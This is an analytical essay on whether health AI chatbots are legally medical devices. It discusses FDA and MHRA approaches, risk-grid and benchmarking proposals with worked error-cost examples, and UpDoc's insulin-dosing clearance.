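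Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (May 2026) that this statement doesn't settle the matter. The FDA can infer a company's intention from any relevant source, including a product's design and what the company knows about how customers use it. People will predictably ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor. If OpenAI lets the product answer, they argue, diagnosis is part of its design. A product with several functions comes under the FDA's authority if even one of them is medical.

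They are mainly worried about false negatives. Someone who is wrongly told that a symptom is harmless may delay treatment, and people who can't easily afford a doctor have the strongest incentive to believe it.

In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice took the contrary view that a product can be suitable for medical use without having a medical purpose. The case concerned BioSemi's system for recording electrical activity in the brain. A competitor argued that the system was a medical device. BioSemi replied that it had no medical purpose, even if somebody could convert it into diagnostic equipment. The court decided that such a product is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The recitals of the 2017 regulation similarly exclude general-purpose software, even when people use it in a healthcare setting.

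American law is less favourable to manufacturers, but a manufacturer's knowledge of how people use its product isn't always enough to establish its intended use there either. Under a 2021 FDA rule, a company doesn't intend a new use merely because it knows that doctors use its device that way. The rule covers only devices already lawfully on the market, so OpenAI couldn't rely on it directly.

The contrary view has a good answer to the argument about missing safeguards, which is that a search engine would also be a medical device if failing to block medical questions were enough to show a medical purpose. The Petrie-Flom Center article also notes that OpenAI's advertising doesn't mention safeguards against misuse, but this is weak evidence that the product has none.

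But OpenAI's own description of the product supports a stronger argument. The company advertises help with understanding a particular person's test results, based on that person's records. Even if only the manufacturer's claims matter, we still have to decide whether this is a medical purpose. A disclaimer about diagnosis doesn't settle the question if explaining the results amounts to diagnosis.

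MedTech Dive reports, however, that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's remit. While that remains true, American device law doesn't require OpenAI to decide how many needless appointments are worth accepting to avoid a missed illness, or to show how often ChatGPT Health makes either error. OpenAI may study both, but the user suffers the harm from a missed illness.

### The AI Airlock workshop

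British regulators have examined two products close to this boundary. The AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing how device rules apply to AI, held a workshop in February 2026 for companies, clinicians, regulators, academics and patient representatives. The MHRA stresses that the workshop report is not a statement of its policy.

One of the products, Nu, is a health coach based on a language model. Its maker, Numan, currently treats it as a wellness tool and plans to add explanations of users' blood test results. The participants thought Nu might come close to being a medical device once it interpreted an individual's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. ChatGPT Health also interprets test results, so by that criterion it would be at least close to being a medical device.

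The participants also looked for signs of a medical purpose in a product's wording. They thought an output such as "You have this disease" would probably make a chatbot a device, while "You may have this disease" would not, because it leaves the decision to the user. This is a poor test, because someone who hears that they may be having a heart attack has just as much reason to call an ambulance. A company could also avoid regulation by adding one word to each answer. And if a vague "may" were legally safer than a probability, the test might discourage companies from stating uncertainty clearly.

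Their broader conclusion was better. They considered simple disclaimers insufficient and wanted the product's actual function and risks to decide whether it is a device. They also recognised that the same words can serve different purposes for different people. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, but they thought it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication.

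The other product, TORTUS, listens to consultations and writes clinical notes. Its maker has registered it in Class I, the lowest class, but it is unclear when it would count as supporting decisions rather than keeping records. Participants pointed out that an error about a patient's allergies is worse than other mistakes in a summary, and that a low error rate can still affect many people. If a tool left out an important allergy in one consultation in 10,000, 5 million consultations would produce 500 such errors. An evaluator who counted every wrong sentence equally would miss how much more serious the allergy errors are, even though TORTUS has only one job.

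They also worried that doctors would stop checking the notes as the tool proved reliable. The purpose on the label might still describe a doctor reviewing a draft, even though nobody was reviewing it in practice.

### The FDA's two axes of risk

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) is a discussion paper, not official guidance. The agency asks 26 questions in the paper and leaves open whether it already has the legal power to carry out its ideas.

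It proposes to assess the risk of a function on two axes. One is what the software does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions on this axis:

- giving information without directing the user, such as a score for the risk of heart disease;
- giving information that directs an action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care;
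- taking an action under a clinician's supervision;
- taking an action autonomously.

The other axis is how serious the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, reports some of the agency's examples:

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
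|---|---|---|
| Gives information | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the first axis may be a continuum. The FDA would judge an output by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction wouldn't make it less directive. This is better than the workshop's distinction between "have" and "may have". The agency would also consider whole conversations, because a chat can begin with general information and end with an instruction.

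Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes to the usual way of assessing a device's risk, by the probability of harm and its severity. The comparison is helpful, but the first axis covers only part of the probability. A fuller calculation would be

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{wrong output}) \times P(\text{someone acts on it} \mid \text{wrong output}) \times \text{severity}.$$

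The first axis mainly concerns the middle term. Suppose a wrong output does €20,000 of harm if nobody catches it. A supervised tool is wrong in 1% of cases and doctors catch 90% of its errors, so its expected harm is €20 per case. An autonomous tool that is wrong in 0.05% of cases has an expected harm of €10 per case, even though it would rank as riskier under the framework. If doctors became complacent and caught only half of the supervised tool's errors, its expected harm would rise to €100 per case.

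The FDA's framework is therefore for deciding how much evidence to ask for, not which product is better. It needs to work before anyone has measured the error rate. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing risk classes. The FDA also leaves open which functions are devices. The grid would rate advice about chest pain as high-risk, but it would not apply to a chatbot that the FDA didn't regulate as a device.

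### Testing a model as if it were a doctor

Since a chatbot can receive far more kinds of input than anyone could test, the FDA is considering an approach inspired by how doctors qualify. Medical students take exams, practise under supervision, and face further assessment later in their careers, without being tested on every patient they might meet.

Benchmarking is the equivalent of the exam. It tests the device on many cases without using it in real care. According to Innolitics, the FDA suggests ten elements, from which evaluators would choose based on the device's intended use and risk. Three concern safety (recognising emergencies, staying within scope and admitting uncertainty), and four concern clinical skill (knowledge, gathering information, calculation and communication). Two concern whether performance stays consistent across repeated runs and across patient groups, and one concerns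 agents that plan and carry out several steps.

Because good exam results may not carry over to practice, the FDA also proposes clinical confirmation. There are five methods, roughly in order of how rigorous they are and how much they expose patients to the device:

1. Run the device on records from past patients.
2. Run it alongside current care, but hide its outputs from clinicians.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
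4. Ask clinicians to judge its outputs on real cases.
5. Carry out a prospective study, such as a randomised trial.

Low-risk devices might need only the less demanding methods. For questions with no single right answer, the comparator could be a panel of clinicians or the median practising clinician.

Comparing a device with a clinician doesn't remove the need to weigh errors. The FDA would count both kinds of error in recognising emergencies, so a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would do badly. But suppose the median clinician, handling the same 10,000 triage requests as models A and B, missed 10 emergencies and sent 300 people to hospital unnecessarily. If a needless visit costs €100, the results are:

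| | Missed emergencies | Needless visits | Cost if a miss costs €20,000 | Cost if a miss costs €2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 10 | 300 | €230,000 | €50,000 |
| Model A | 14 | 200 | €300,000 | €48,000 |
| Model B | 2 | 600 | €100,000 | €64,000 |

Only B beats the clinician if a missed emergency costs €20,000, and only A does if it costs €2,000. Both models would fail if the FDA required a device to be at least as good as the clinician on both kinds of error. Lenz makes the related criticism that the agency doesn't explain how developers should arrive at the requirements from which they derive their pass marks. Lenz argues that this question should come before the choice of tests.

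The analogy with doctors has another weakness. Examiners have long experience of how exam results relate to work on the ward, and a doctor who passes a difficult exam rarely fails at something elementary. Evaluators don't yet have comparable experience with language models. Clinical confirmation could provide some, but only for the uses it covers.

The FDA's proposal is also narrower than a doctor's licence, which covers many conditions without separate permission for each, because the agency would still assess a device for its intended use. Weissman suggested to Penn LDI that regulators could go further and authorise "generalized" decision support without tying it to particular conditions. This would suit a general-purpose model better than treating it as if it had one purpose. But as Weissman acknowledged, probably nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a broad tool is safe and effective.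 To grant a general licence, regulators would also have to combine results across many medical uses, so they would again have to choose between averages, minimum standards and worst cases.

### The finished product and the model inside it

The FDA wants to evaluate the final device as users will encounter it, not the general-purpose model it is built on. That makes sense because the same model can behave very differently in different products, but it makes the device manufacturer responsible for errors that may come from somebody else's model.

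To help manufacturers, the agency suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with it, including known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates. Manufacturers could refer to these files with the developer's permission. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any use. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges in its paper that developers have little incentive to disclose such information.

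*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors, who don't want to take on more responsibility themselves, are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance. They argue that the companies are best able to evaluate their own tools. This argument is convincing for errors that appear in testing, but less so for errors that depend on how a hospital uses the device, including whether anyone has time to check its notes.

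The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy with clients who would benefit, favours this partly because the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company. A sound statistical argument also supports it. If a device makes a fatal error once in 100,000 consultations, a study of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of detecting the error, while monitoring might detect it eventually. But that would happen only after the error had occurred in a patient's care, so the trade is easier to justify for frequent, reversible errors than for rare, fatal ones.

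### UpDoc's narrow clearance

UpDoc shows how differently the FDA treats a product with a tightly defined purpose. The FDA (2025) cleared the software on 23 December 2025 for adults with type 2 diabetes. A healthcare provider sets the insulin plan, including the starting dose, blood glucose target and rules for changing the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking, and the software calculates the next dose from the plan.

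The software can't change a dose by more than 20% at a time unless the provider decides otherwise. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry lists the software as a drug dose calculator.

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dosing program. The company tested its software, its security and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records clinical studies as "not applicable". So even a very narrow purpose didn't lead to measuring the harm from errors in actual patients. The FDA instead judged whether UpDoc was as safe and effective as d-Nav. The provider does most of the weighing of errors when setting the plan, since a lower glucose target reduces the risk of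 too little insulin and increases the risk of too much.

Reports conflict about whether UpDoc's software is a generative AI device. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models. But after the discussion paper came out in August, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI.

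The FDA's records suggest that the two sides use different definitions. The FDA defined such a device, in a briefing for a 2024 committee meeting, as one in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". Its clearance documents for UpDoc mention a conversational agent but no language model, and they require any later changes to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic". Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes the same division, with a language model handling the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculating the dose. The FDA can therefore regard UpDoc as a dose calculator with a conversational interface, while the company can truthfully say that patients talk to a language model.

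McGuireWoods and Steptoe both connect UpDoc's announcement to the December clearance. This seems more likely than the possibility that Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) raised at the time, that the company was referring to a newer clearance that was not yet public.

It is also debatable whether the language model is integral. It doesn't choose the dose, but if a patient reports a glucose of 118 and the model records 180, the fixed algorithm will calculate the dose from the wrong number. Innolitics therefore considers extracting facts from the conversation the riskiest part of such a design. Whatever the FDA calls the product, an evaluator would want to know how often those mistakes happen and how much they change the dose.

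### When patients use a chatbot instead

Safeguards like UpDoc's have a drawback that tests of the device alone don't reveal. Participants in the AI Airlock workshop observed that strict limits may make people less interested in a regulated tool, especially when general-purpose models will answer the same question. A patient whose insulin app has locked can ask a chatbot what dose to take. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the app's record will show only that the app locked correctly.

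The participants strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would prevent some harm, but it would also leave people without advice when no regulated alternative is available, such as outside clinic hours. Whether a ban would help depends on what those people would do instead. Some would call a doctor, some would use a search engine, and some would ignore a symptom that the chatbot would have told them to take seriously.
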